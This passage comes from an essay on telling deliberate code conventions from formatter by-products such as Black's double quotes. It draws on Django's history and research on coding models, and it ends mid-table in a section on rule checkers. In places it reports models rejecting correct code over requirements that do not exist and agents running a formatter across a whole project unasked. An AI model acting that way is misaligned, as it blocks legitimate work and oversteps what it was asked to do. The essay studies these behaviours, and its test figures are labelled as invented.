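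The evidence is correlational. The researchers did not measure how much of the code came from models, and they acknowledge that some of the trends began before language models were in wide use. They think models probably sped those trends up. Each repository's date comes from its paper, so the figures for 2023 and 2025 describe different projects. Different people may have published in those years, or more of them may have used linters that check names.

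The study puts one-word names like `fetch` in a separate "lowercase" category, although PEP 8 allows them, so the 49.8 percent snake_case share understates how many function names follow PEP 8. The share would also rise if programmers began to write `fetch_status` instead of `fetch`, even though both names follow PEP 8.

### Why the origin of model code is hard to recover

Improta and colleagues warn that developers commit model-written code after limited inspection, and that the next generation of models trains on it. Suppose a `parceltrack` developer asks a model for a function, renames two variables and deletes an unused argument. Black reformats the result, and the developer commits it under their own name. A corpus builder who collects the latest version of every file gets a function that looks like all the others.

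`shipment_pb2.py` has a notice and a filename that mark it as generated, and anyone with `shipment.proto` can generate it again. For a function written by a language model, the prompt is probably lost, the same prompt might produce different code, and the model may no longer be available. The function also resembles human code because the model was trained on human code.

Records made when code is written are therefore more useful than later detection. Some agents, for instance, commit under their own account names, but a corpus without version history loses that information. Xu, Huang and colleagues relied on dates, taking their sample of human code from contest solutions written before 2020, when language models had barely affected programming. An auditor can also use dates within a single project, if it is old enough. If nearly all its function names were already in snake_case in 2019,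 a language model didn't introduce the pattern.

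## Deciding whether a regularity is a deliberate convention

An early date can rule out a language model as the source of the snake_case names in `parceltrack`, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the project expects snake_case. To decide that, an auditor has to combine several kinds of evidence, of which frequency is the easiest to collect and to overrate.

### What frequency can show

Naturalize, which learns a project's style from its files, is a careful attempt to infer conventions from frequency. If a programmer asks it about a parameter named `tid`, it searches the project's other files for names used in similar surroundings, such as `tracking_id`, and tries each in place of `tid`. Allamanis and colleagues score each version by the average log probability of its tokens under a language model trained on the project. This score is the cross-entropy from the OpenStack study with the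 sign reversed, so a higher score means the code is more like the rest of the project.

Naturalize suggests a new name only if its score exceeds the original's by a set margin. If a 20-token snippet is 30 times as probable with `tracking_id` as with `tid`, the scores differ by ln(30)/20, or about 0.17. Naturalize would suggest the change with a margin of 0.1 but not 0.2.

For layout, Naturalize turns whitespace into tokens that record either the number of spaces or the line breaks and change in indentation. It replaces all names with one placeholder, since names presumably don't affect the spacing. It also records each token's position in the line, so the model can learn that a line break becomes more likely as a line gets longer.

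Allamanis and colleagues tested Naturalize on ten popular Java projects. They hid one file at a time, trained the model on the rest of the project, and checked whether Naturalize could recover the hidden file's names and layout. Its top suggestions for names were 94 percent accurate when it made suggestions at half of the places where it could, and its layout suggestions were 98 percent accurate when it made them for half of the whitespace. Naturalize could skip the places where it was least confident, so these figures don't describe whole files.

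Naturalize is meant to be descriptive, so its evaluation counted a suggestion as correct if it matched the original code, regardless of what had produced that code. Running a formatter over all ten projects before the test would probably have raised the layout score without changing what any developer expected.

"Learning Natural Coding Conventions" tests whether its tool, Naturalize, would spread bad names. When names in the training files were replaced with uninformative ones, Naturalize suggested such names less often than they occurred. Uninformative names are easy for it to avoid because they appear in so many different places that the code around them is hard to predict. Formatter output is extremely predictable, so the same safeguard doesn't work against it.

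In a later survey, Allamanis and colleagues connect the predictability of code with developers' preference for familiar code, which is easier to understand and maintain. That preference could well support a convention, but a formatter makes code just as predictable whether or not developers have it.

Low consistency is somewhat more informative than high consistency, since a strictly enforced rule should leave few exceptions. In one Microsoft codebase, some empty methods had a space between their braces and others didn't, and Allamanis and colleagues concluded that there was no implicit convention to follow. However, inconsistency doesn't prove that there is no convention, because people may hold to a rule that they enforce badly.

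### Five questions

An auditor can learn more by asking five questions about a pattern:

1. Does anyone state it? The statement may be in a style guide, a lint configuration, a record of a decision or a reviewer's "we always do this".
2. Has anyone corrected a departure from it, and did the code's author accept the correction?
3. Did the pattern exist before the tool that now produces it?
4. Does it continue where the tool doesn't run? According to Black's *Doctest Formatting*, for example, Black doesn't format code examples inside docstrings or documentation files.
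5. Did anyone choose the setting that produces it?

An accepted correction is the strongest evidence of a deliberate convention, because it directly records an expectation. A pattern is almost certainly a by-product if it appeared when a tool was introduced, occurs only where that tool runs, and depends on a default that nobody discussed. For the many patterns in between, "undetermined" is a better label than a guess.

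Each answer can mislead. A style guide may contain a rule copied from the tool's defaults. A pattern may appear in code the tool doesn't process because programmers are used to the tool's output or pasted code it had formatted. And a team may have left a setting unchanged because they discussed it and liked it.

A changed setting is clearer evidence of a deliberate convention. Black's option to leave quotation marks unchanged is meant for projects that already have a convention about them. In *Switching to using a universal code formatter*, a discussion in the beets music-library project, a contributor notes that Black's developers tell new projects to avoid the option. A project that uses it therefore probably had such a convention when it adopted Black. A project that doesn't use it may have had no convention or may have given one up.

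### How Django changed its quotes

The Django web framework project left an unusually full record of giving up a convention. In a 2013 mailing-list thread, *When to use single quotes and double quotes*, Andres Osinski recommended double quotes for text that people will read and single quotes for everything else. This was one person's suggestion, so it is weak evidence of a convention.

A reviewer's correction can also be evidence of a deliberate convention. After a reviewer asked for single quotes in a pull request, Anton Samarchyan couldn't find the rule in Django's style guide. *Styleguide missing* is Samarchyan's request to add it. The developer who took on the request decided to add other guidelines too, based on comments they often made in reviews. So at least one reviewer had been enforcing unwritten rules, and the project wrote them down only after a contributor asked.

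Django's *Coding style* then told contributors to use single quotes unless the string contained one. It also told them not to waste time converting old code, so old files could keep their double quotes indefinitely.

In April 2019, Tobias McNulty estimated how much of Django's code Black would change (*Proposal to format Django using black*, 2019). In the tests, it would change about 41 percent of the lines, but only 16 percent if it left quotes alone, so about a quarter of the lines would change only because of their quotes. In the main code, the figures were 27 and 19 percent. Single quotes were evidently common, but not universal. In *DEP 0008*, the formal proposal to adopt Black, Augustin (2019) described Django's use of quotes as inconsistent. Some parts of the code, including some of Augustin's own, used different quotes for text meant for people and text meant for machines, but Augustin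 now thought this convention was "too hard to enforce to be worth the effort".

Django's developers adopted Black with its default settings once it had a stable version. Felisiak's *Formatting Code with Black* records the steps, including a commit that reformatted the code and an automatic check on GitHub. A later edition of Django's *Coding style* no longer has the rule about single quotes, and it lowers the maximum line length from 119 characters to 88, giving Black's line length as the reason.

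From a count of quotes in today's files, a reader would infer a firm rule in favour of double quotes and would not learn that reviewers used to ask for single ones. A written statement isn't enough evidence either, because the line-length rule is a real rule but its number came from the tool.

For a while, Black didn't format the Python examples in Django's documentation. Melchiorre, in *Format python code blocks in documentation files*, asked for the same formatting there so that learners would find the examples consistent with the code. Other developers agreed and added a second tool, blacken-docs, to do it. The request shows that people wanted the documentation to match the code, but not that they wanted double quotes in particular.

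### Silence before and after a formatter

At `parceltrack`, by contrast, nobody has ever written or said anything about quotes. This silence counts as evidence only if reviewers had something to object to.

*Three Cheers for blacken-docs* (2021) describes a contributor to an open-source project who disliked Black's double quotes and replaced them with single quotes throughout the code examples. When the contributor opened a pull request, an automatic service ran blacken-docs, changed all the quotes back and added the result to the request. By the time the maintainer looked at it, there was nothing left to review. The review would have been empty whether the maintainer cared strongly about double quotes or not at all.

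This kind of silence is becoming more common. Ueda, Ihara and colleagues' case study of OpenStack, *Impact of Coding Style Checker on Code Review*, describes a shift from laborious manual checks by reviewers to automatic style checkers. The best source of reviewers' opinions about layout is therefore the review comments from before a project adopted its formatter.

Suppose that in the year before `parceltrack` adopted Black, reviewers read 60 new single-quoted strings and commented on none of them. An auditor wants to judge whether the team had a norm in favour of double quotes. As in the test for a formatter, the auditor weighs each piece of evidence by a ratio, here its probability if the team had the norm divided by its probability if the team didn't.

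Nearly all strings in `parceltrack` have double quotes today. Black would produce that result with or without a norm, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the consistency is no evidence either way. The lack of review comments about quotes since the project adopted Black also has a ratio of 1, because no single-quoted string reaches a reviewer.

The earlier silence is different. Suppose that, if there were a norm, a reviewer would comment on a departure 5 percent of the time. The probability of no comment on any of the 60 would be:

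0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

If there were no norm, silence would be practically certain, so the likelihood ratio is 0.046 to 1, or about 22 to 1 in favour of "no norm". An auditor who started at even odds would now put the probability of a norm at about 4 percent, while one who started at 10 to 1 in favour of a norm would still put it at 32 percent.

The 5 percent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

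| Chance that a reviewer comments on a departure, if there is a norm | Probability of silence on all 60 | Odds in favour of "no norm" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 22 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.0018 | 556 to 1 |

To reach odds of 20 to 1, an auditor needs the number of departures to be roughly 3 divided by the comment rate, which is about 60 departures at a 5 percent rate and 300 at 1 percent.

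Reviewers may flag only a small share of convention violations. *Does code review really remove coding convention violations?* (Han, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2020) analysed 16,442 review requests from four Eclipse projects and found that violations accumulated as the code grew, even though developers had reviewed the changes. The researchers also read 1,268 requests in which violations disappeared, and found that only a minority of those violations were removed because a reviewer flagged them. These findings don't give the rate at which reviewers flag each violation. An auditor can get a more relevant estimate by taking another layout rule that the same project is known to have had and counting how often reviewers mentioned departures from it.

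The calculation also assumes that the 60 chances to comment were independent. If the strings came from 12 pull requests, and each reviewer either noticed quotes throughout a pull request or didn't notice them at all, there were only 12 independent chances. At 5 percent each, the probability of silence would be 0.95^12, or 0.54, and the odds would fall below 2 to 1. This correction can matter more than the choice between 2 and 5 percent.

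Even without a norm, a reviewer may comment on a departure simply because they prefer double quotes. If that happened for 1 percent of departures, the odds would fall from 22 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

The auditor must also be right about what counts as a departure from the convention. Under the convention that Osinski recommended, `params={'id': tracking_id}` is correct, so a reviewer's silence about it would not be evidence against that convention. Reviewers may also have made requests in a chat that the auditor can't see.

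Finally, the figures cover the period before Black, and the developers may have come to care about double quotes since then. Code that Black doesn't format can help show whether they have. If the recent examples in the `parceltrack` README mix both kinds of quotes and nobody has complained, a new norm is unlikely.

### Is formatter output a convention?

Suppose `parceltrack` adds a build check that rejects any file Black would change. A single-quoted string can now fail the build. Because a failed build is a sanction, double quotes might now seem to be a convention, regardless of what reviewers thought of them before.

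There is a good case that Black's output counts as a deliberate convention. The team adopted Black, its members know what it produces, and they don't accept code in any other form. Augustin wrote of Django's reviews that "Whatever the formatter does is the expected result, by definition." The proposal also allowed developers to turn Black off for a block of code only in extreme cases, not because they disagreed with its style.

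One objection is that the team's only norm is "run Black". Nobody cares which quotes a developer types. An early version of Black's README recommends using "whatever is faster to type" and leaving the conversion to Black. A developer whose build fails can fix it with one command, without learning which strings were at fault. The team's expectations also change whenever the tool does. When Black's 2023 style came out, Felisiak applied it to Django's code, and the ticket records no debate about the new layout.

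A third position is that the question makes no difference to someone writing code. Django's guide tells contributors to respect the style of the surrounding code "as a primary goal". In a project that uses Black, a programmer who copies the surrounding code will write double quotes, which is acceptable whether the project's norm is to use double quotes or to use Black.

The philosopher David Lewis's account of convention helps to show what the first two positions disagree about. Lewis held that a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, a situation in which people do better by matching their actions to one another's. Driving on the right is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's original definition from 1969. A regularity in the behaviour of a group is a convention if, in the situations it covers:

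- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that all or all but one of the others conform;
- everyone would have preferred conformity to some incompatible alternative, if the others had conformed to that instead.

These facts must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Lewis later required these conditions to hold only nearly always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix* on Lewis explains that the later version also requires each person's belief that others conform to give that person a reason to conform.

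Running Black fits that last condition very well. If everyone else at `parceltrack` runs it, a developer who uses another formatter will fill each pull request with irrelevant layout changes. If everyone else used a different formatter, the developer would have the same reason to use that one. Typing double quotes fits the condition badly, because Black makes the quotes consistent regardless of what anyone types.

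Someone who thinks double quotes are the convention can reply that the relevant behaviour is submitting code, not typing it. Everyone submits double-quoted code, expects others to do the same and would dislike a mixture. Described this way, double quotes come much closer to meeting Lewis's conditions, so the definition alone doesn't settle the dispute.

Lewis's definition also differs from the one used so far for code conventions, because it doesn't mention sanctions or what people ought to do. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms anyway, since people are likely to disapprove when they see someone defy a shared expectation. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency isn't enough, because a group could in theory have a Lewisian convention without treating it as a norm.

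Lewis's definition requires a convention to have an alternative that would serve the team equally well. Leaving out the timeouts in `parceltrack` wouldn't, so the definition seems to exclude a practice that reviewers plainly enforce. But the team could have put one timeout in a shared helper function instead of repeating it in every call, so the form of the practice is partly arbitrary even though its general aim isn't. Some philosophers, such as Seumas Miller, reject the requirement and argue that a practice can be a convention without a conventional alternative.

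Projects with only one developer are another hard case. Lewis's *Convention* describes a practice of a group, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) says that his account is arguably still the standard one in philosophy. The note argues, however, that individuals often develop their own conventions, which coordinate their past and future selves. A lone programmer who always writes `tracking_id` to find it later would be an example. Such a project has no reviewers to consult, so an auditor would have to look for notes the programmer left or commits that correct the programmer's own earlier names.

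#### A change of formatter

The positions are easier to separate if we imagine that `parceltrack` replaces Black. A formatter called blue defaults to single quotes. Pybites' *Single or double quotes in Python?* quotes an argument for them from the book *Fluent Python*, which is that Python itself uses single quotes by default when it displays a string.

If double quotes are a convention at `parceltrack`, someone will probably object to switching away from them or ask for a way to keep them. If the convention is only to run the project's formatter, one commit will change all the strings and nobody will mind. Copying the surrounding code works before and after the switch, but not during it, when an unfinished branch still contains double quotes.

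Django's developers had mixed reactions to a similar change. In comments Augustin collected, James Bennett objected that several of Black's rules made code harder to read. Josh Smeaton had hated Black's choice of double quotes at first but had come to prefer how they looked. A by-product can become a convention if enough people come to share a preference like Smeaton's and would object if the next formatter changed it.

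#### A project without a formatter

Now suppose a `parceltrack` developer contributes to another project, which has no formatter and mostly uses single quotes. Even if double quotes are a convention at `parceltrack`, that convention applies only there. The norm of running Black doesn't apply to the other project either, and running it would rewrite lines unrelated to the contribution. Copying the surrounding code again gives the right quote style, at least in consistent files.

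It is much less help to a reviewer, who has to decide what to object to. A reviewer who asked for double quotes in this project would be enforcing a rule the project doesn't have. At `parceltrack` the same comment would be pointless, because Black will change the quotes anyway. The distinction makes no difference to much everyday writing, but it matters for reviewing code and for predicting what a team will do when its tools change.

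In `parceltrack`, running Black is best described as a convention and double quotes as a by-product. Django is a less clear case because its developers debated double quotes before accepting them. But Augustin accepted them mainly because following Black's default would be simpler, and a team with that reason would probably accept single quotes from a tool that defaulted to them. A project would have a convention about the quotes themselves if it turned on a linter rule for double quotes before it had a formatter, or kept asking for them in files the formatter skips.

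### Verdicts on the five regularities

The table applies the five questions to `parceltrack`. It includes two invented findings: the README examples mix both kinds of quotes, and in two review threads a reviewer asked to rename `fetchStatus` to `fetch_status` and the author agreed.

| Regularity | Verdict | Deciding evidence | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings have double quotes | By-product of Black | Reviewers ignored single quotes before Black, nobody chose the setting, and the README mixes both kinds | Developers insist on keeping double quotes when they change formatter |
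| Lines wrap at 88 characters | By-product of Black | The number is Black's default, and differs from the basic limit in the guide that newcomers receive | A record shows that the team discussed 88 and agreed on it |
| Function names are in snake_case | Convention | PEP 8 asks for it, authors accepted two corrections, and Black doesn't rename functions | Reviewers regularly accept other styles in new code |
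| Message modules end in `_pb2.py` | By-product at `parceltrack`, though a deliberate choice by the compiler's designers | The compiler names the files, and nobody at the project chose the ending | Reviewers ask for the same ending on files that people write by hand |
| Network calls set an explicit timeout | Convention | Four reviewers corrected nine authors, and none of the project's tools adds a timeout | The requests turn out to concern one faulty server, not network calls in general |

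## Testing what a coding model has absorbed

The timeouts in `parceltrack` are a convention and the double quotes are a by-product, but a coding model's training data would contain both in the same form. An auditor has to test the model on projects with different styles to find out whether it treats the quotes as a rule.

### Reproducing, imposing and defending

A model can do three things with a pattern such as double quotes:

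- It *reproduces* the pattern if it writes double quotes where the surrounding code has them, or where there is no surrounding code.
- It *imposes* the pattern if it writes double quotes in a project that uses single ones, or changes quotes that are already there.
- It *defends* the pattern if it claims, in a review or in answer to a question, that single quotes break a rule the project doesn't have.

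Reproducing a pattern is no evidence that a model treats it as a norm. When a model writes a string, it has to use some kind of quotation mark, and the more common kind is a sensible guess. For the same reason, even if models did speed up the spread of snake_case names on GitHub, that wouldn't show that they treat snake_case as a rule.

Imposing a pattern suggests that the model treats it as a norm, but it can be just a habit. A British driver in France may drift to the left on an empty road without believing that it is wrong to drive on the right. Defending a pattern is stronger evidence because the model flags departures as faults, as a human reviewer does when enforcing a convention.

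A model may show one of these three behaviours without the others, so an auditor should measure them separately. For example, a model might correctly explain that Black produced the quotes in `parceltrack`, then convert every single-quoted string to double quotes in a project that has never used Black.

### JetBrains and Black

*Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in JetBrains programming editors, such as PyCharm, that suggests the rest of a line as the user types. Its Python model, with 100 million parameters, is small enough to run on the user's own computer.

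While prototyping, the team ran Black on both the training files and the code that the model received from the user's editor. This simplified the stylistic patterns, so the model was easier to train to a good standard. But its suggestions then clashed with the style of users' own projects, which the team calls a "massive problem".

Black also needs syntactically correct code, and half-typed files often have syntax errors. To ship Black with the feature, the team would have had to rewrite it in Kotlin, the language of the editor plug-in. They removed the formatting step.

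Semenkin and colleagues published no figures for the improvement in training or the clash with users' style. The case is also from 2024, and the model was tiny compared with those behind today's coding agents.

Black replaced any single quotes in a file with double quotes before the model received the code, so the model had no evidence of the user's style. To the user, the product imposed double quotes, but the model only reproduced the style of its input. The clash therefore doesn't show that the model favored Black's style over the user's. An auditor who finds a similar clash should check what the product does to the code before attributing the clash to the model.

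The team also notes that strict formatting can look beneficial when the test code is formatted too. If both the training and test files are formatted with Black, a model scores well by writing in Black's style, and the results don't show how that style clashes with users' own.

The final version of the feature still deletes blank lines and replaces indentation with markers for where each block begins and ends. The model therefore can't learn from its training files whether people indent by two spaces or four.

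### Removing the formatting

In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models need formatted code. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, to fill in a missing middle section in each of 1,317 Java, C++, C# and Python programs. Each model received every program twice, once with standard formatting and once with only the indentation, spaces and line breaks that the language required.

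Removing the formatting reduced input tokens by 24.5 percent on average. The reduction was 34.9 percent for Java but only 6.5 percent for Python, where indentation and line breaks are part of the grammar. Accuracy, measured by whether the completed program passed its tests, hardly changed. No model's score in any language fell by more than 4.2 percentage points, and none of the falls was statistically significant.

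The models still mostly wrote formatted code. Output tokens fell by only about 2.5 percent on average, and by 11.5 percent at most, so the layout of the surrounding code had little influence on theirs.

Clear instructions had much more influence. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed instructions to delete all unnecessary spacing, its output shrank by an average of 27.2 percent. It stayed as accurate in Java, C++ and C#, but not in Python. A shorter instruction to write "code without formatting" had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Given the detailed instructions, Gemini 1.5 also deleted necessary spaces, writing `staticbool` for `static bool`, and its accuracy in C++ fell from 67.2 to 11.1 percent.

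Extra training on just 50 unformatted Java examples also reduced the number of tokens the models wrote, by 35.9 percent for Gemini 1.5 and 24.8 percent for GPT-4o, with no significant loss of accuracy.

Formatted layout was a strong habit for these models. They kept to it even when the surrounding code was laid out differently, but an instruction or 50 examples could change it. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a model would impose one project's style on another. Hardly any project squeezes its code onto as few lines as possible, so a model that restores the line breaks may just be repairing what looks like damage. Single quotes are far more common, and a model might copy them readily.

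### Controlling style with instructions and examples

Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, studied whether control over style lasts when a model revises its own code. In 160 sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a Python program to summarize data files, then received a request to improve the program's readability, maintainability and error handling. The sessions differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task. The prompt was empty, asked for minimal code, showed two short functions as examples, or combined the request for minimal code with the examples.

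| System prompt | Average tokens at first | Tokens added in revision | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 266 | 10% |
| Examples | 2,036 | 268 | 13% |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 175 | 16% |
| Instructions and examples | 759 | 126 | 17% |

Instructions shortened the first version far more than examples did, and programs written under instructions were still much shorter after revision. Bohr concludes that instructions also restrain later growth, because those programs gained fewer tokens in revision. That conclusion is less safe, because they grew by a larger percentage than the others.

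A few sentences could therefore largely override this model's tendency to be wordy. Bohr measured length, documentation, error handling and the number of functions, so the result may not apply to quotes or line breaks.

Layout can also be an explicit setting. *Style2Code* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a sample of code into 34 numbers, nine of which cover spacing and layout. A model trained for the purpose uses these numbers to rewrite a given program in the sample's style. It matched the target style better than earlier systems, but it learned from about 337,000 examples made for this task, so it reveals little about what an ordinary model does by default. None of the 34 numbers records which kind of quote the code uses.

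### Default choices and project style

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of models' own style with a project's. It tested four coding agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, on adding a feature to a small Python web application. The feature involved one of six choices between equally correct forms, such as `project_id` or `projectId`.

When the project contained no relevant examples, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the relevant files used the opposite form, the agents followed the project in 359 of 360 runs. The surrounding code can therefore override even a nearly unanimous default. However, the runs with existing examples included an instruction to follow the project's conventions, so the agents may have copied more than they would have otherwise.

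The agents were less consistent in four open-source projects, where the task gave no guidance on choices such as whether to wrap a server's response in an extra layer called `data`. When the neighbouring code wrapped responses this way, the agents did the same in 148 of 210 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so in 30 runs on a Go project, but always did in two of the other projects. A model may impose its default in one project and not in another.

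The position of the examples also mattered. Agents adopted the unusual form 96 percent of the time when three files for the same part of the application used it, but 4 percent of the time when the three files were for a different part. This could mislead an auditor who puts single quotes in one folder and asks for code in another.

None of the six choices concerned layout, and a formatter could not have produced any of them. The study shows that agents readily copy a project's names and structure, but it does not show whether they treat patterns left by a formatter as rules.

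### Has anyone tested the distinction directly?

No published study appears to test directly whether a coding model can tell a tool's output from a rule that people have stated. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work. Its system, RepoNorm, uses language models to compile a project's norms before an agent starts work. When it reads a project's documents and settings, it separates requirements from recommendations and from plain descriptions.

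RepoNorm also infers norms from code and looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, a Python templating library, several functions return a special "undefined" value for an empty list. Its first hypothesis covered every function that turns a list into a single value, but `sum` and `join` behave differently. RepoNorm then narrowed the rule to functions that pick out one item, such as `first` and `max`. In a sample of the norms it produced, 86 percent were correct.

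Looking for counterexamples works well for testing a hypothesis about how functions behave, but it is a poor way to tell whether a formatter's output is a norm. Black leaves almost no exceptions, so "strings have double quotes" would pass more easily than many real conventions. RepoNorm also uses a model to judge whether a pattern is specific to the project and useful to contributors, which might exclude the double-quote pattern.

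Studies of code review by models offer only indirect evidence. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that five models often judged correct programs as failing their requirements. On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73 percent when it also had to explain its answer and fix any fault.

The models rarely gave style as the reason for rejecting correct code. Of their 4,190 explanations, 87 percent claimed a logical error, a mistake at a boundary value, a misread requirement or a requirement that didn't exist. But the models had to judge whether the code worked, and the longest prompt included instructions to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. In an open-ended review, they might flag layout more often.

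Records of real reviews don't settle the question either. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines 17,500 comments by the automated reviewer CodeRabbit that developers rejected. In 18.3 percent of cases, the comment conflicted with the developers' personal coding preferences, which could mean anything from quote style to program structure. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), the most common reason for rejecting an agent's comment was that the code reflected an intentional design decision. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) finds that bots reviewing agents' work mainly comment on bug fixes, testing and documentation. Formatters may have tidied much of this code before review, so that few layout problems were left for the bots to comment on.

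### A test with matched projects

An auditor could test the distinction with copies of one small project that differ only in style. The project should be new, so that no model has trained on it. One copy uses double quotes and another single quotes, and neither has a formatter or a rule about quotes. A third copy uses single quotes and has a written rule calling for them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) lists 41 style instructions that could serve as such rules, including "Use single quotes for strings".

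Testing with both single and double quotes helps show whether a model prefers one or is generally careless about quote style. Xu and Wu (2026) did the same for 16 kinds of coding choice in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. The prompts should not ask the model to follow existing conventions, since the aim is to see what it does without that instruction.

Each copy needs three kinds of task:

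- *Completion.* The model fills in a missing line that contains a string.
- *Editing.* The model fixes a small bug that has nothing to do with quotes.
- *Review.* The model reviews a correct pull request written in the project's own style.

An editing task might use this function, which fails because `title` needs parentheses after it:

```python
def format_label(parcel):
    city = parcel['city']
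    return city.title + ', ' + parcel['country']
```

The model only has to write `city.title()`, so if it also changes `'city'` to `"city"`, that change is unwanted. A script can count these changes and should be more reliable than another model. Dodor and Lopes cite a comparison in which linters did better than language models on formatting checks. The script should skip docstrings and strings that contain quotation marks, because PEP 8 has separate advice for both.

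The two main measures are:

unwanted-change rate = edits that change existing quotes / all edits

unfounded-objection rate = reviews that call the project's own style a fault / all reviews

Suppose the auditor writes 50 tasks of each kind and runs each one four times, which gives 200 runs per cell. The invented results are:

| Project | Completions in the wrong style | Edits with unwanted changes | Reviews with unfounded objections |
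|---|---|---|---|
| Double quotes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Single quotes | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Single quotes, with a written rule | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The model leans towards double quotes. It made unwanted changes in 9 percent of edits to the single-quoted project but only 0.5 percent of edits to the double-quoted one, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the changes. It also defended double quotes in 3 percent of its reviews.

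The written rule nearly eliminated all three problems, which suggests that they come from a habit the model can drop. If the rates had stayed high, the auditor would suspect a fixed preference or a general failure to follow written rules. Testing an unrelated rule, such as one about the names of test files, would help to distinguish between those two explanations.

If all 200 runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 9 percent would be about 6 to 14 percent. But runs of the same task tend to have similar results, and with only 50 tasks the interval could be as wide as 4 to 20 percent. Adding tasks would therefore narrow it more than repeating the same ones.

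#### Adding a formatter

These tasks show whether a model imposes or defends double quotes, but not whether it can distinguish a tool's output from a rule. Testing that requires three versions of the double-quoted project: one with no formatter and no rule, one that runs Black on every commit, and one with a written rule for double quotes but no formatter. In each version, the model reviews a pull request with single-quoted strings.

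The auditor counts the reviews that say the strings break a project rule. A suggestion to run Black goes in a separate count, since it correctly identifies what the project expects. So does a suggestion to match the surrounding code, which is reasonable advice even without a rule. The people who sort the comments should not know which version each one came from. Two invented models might produce these counts, again out of 200:

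| Version of the project | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No formatter and no rule | 30 | 118 |
| Black, but no rule | 4 | 121 |
| Written rule, but no formatter | 186 | 125 |

Model A distinguishes a project's stated rules from the effects of a formatter. It almost always flags the quotes when the project has stated a rule, and almost never when Black will change them anyway. Model B flags them about 60 percent of the time in every version. It seems to infer a rule because nearly all the strings look alike, regardless of why.

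The auditor can also ask the model, "Does this project have a rule about quotes, and where does it come from?" This wording is better than "Why does this project require double quotes?", which assumes there is a rule. In the version with Black, a good answer would name the formatter as the source. An answer that cites a nonexistent style guide would be a clear case of defending a by-product.

#### Testing line width

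Line width allows a more specific test because common limits differ. Suppose a project has no formatter and many lines of up to 100 characters. The auditor asks for small fixes in functions that contain lines of 85 and 95 characters, and counts how often the model unnecessarily wraps lines of each length.

A model that imposes Black's default limit of 88 characters would leave the 85-character lines alone and wrap the 95-character ones. A model that imposes PEP 8's basic limit of 79 characters would wrap both. If the model wraps neither, it has either adapted to the project or left alone any lines it didn't need to change. A completion task that needs a new line of about 95 characters would help to show which explanation is right.

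If the model is an agent that can run commands, the auditor should also log the commands it runs. An agent may install Black and run it on the whole project, which would wrap lines and change quotes even if the model never rewrote a line itself. This still counts as imposing a style, but the fix may be as simple as telling the agent not to run a formatter that the project doesn't use.

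## Measuring whether coding agents follow stated project rules

In the invented test with matched projects, one written rule nearly eliminated the unwanted double quotes. Real projects have dozens of written rules, covering subjects from test code to commit messages. An agent's success is usually measured with automatic tests, which don't check most of these rules.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. An agent's patch passed the whole test suite, but one of the tests the agent wrote contained `self.assertTrue(all(...))`. Django's documentation tells contributors to check Boolean values with `assertIs(x, True)` or `assertIs(x, False)` instead. `assertTrue` also accepts other values that Python treats as true, such as a non-empty list. But `all` returns only `True` or `False`, so `assertTrue` and `assertIs(..., True)` check the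 same thing here, and running the code could not have revealed the violation.

### Turning a written rule into a checker

Dang and colleagues built SWE-CC, a benchmark for detecting violations of a project's written rules, which they call policies. It covers the contributor documentation of 12 open-source Python projects. For example, Django asks contributors to write the subject (first line) of a commit message in the past tense and end it with a period. Most projects instead ask for an imperative such as "Add" and no period.

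First, Claude Opus 5, a language model, extracted the obligations from each project's documentation by restating every rule in one sentence. It also recorded each rule's original wording and location, so that a reader can spot additions like those in Kleene's rules.

The next step is to decide whether each rule is checkable and mandatory. The model extracted 1,759 rules. It set aside those that an agent's work would leave no evidence about and those with no definite condition for failure, which left 989. Another 166 were only recommendations, leaving 823. The wording of a rule did not always show whether it was a recommendation or a requirement. Django limits commit messages to 72 characters and SymPy, a mathematics library, limits them to 71, but only SymPy's limit counts as mandatory because the text around Django's permits exceptions.

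The checker then needs a condition for when the policy applies and a test for compliance. Django's policy applies to every commit the agent makes. The final period is easy to test, but no short rule identifies the English past tense. The checker therefore accepts a verb if it ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms, such as "made". Many Django subjects start with a ticket reference like "Fixed #123 --", so the checker looks at the verb after the reference as well as the first word. A simplified version for a single commit looks like this:

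```python
def check(subject):
    if subject is None:  # the agent made no commit
        return "inapplicable"
    if not subject.endswith("."):
        return "violated: no final period"
    if not any(is_past_tense(verb) for verb in leading_verbs(subject)):
        return "violated: wrong tense"
    return "satisfied"
```

Five test cases come with the checker:

| Commit subject | Expected result |
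|---|---|
| `Fixed #123 -- Added truncation to Truncator.` | Satisfied |
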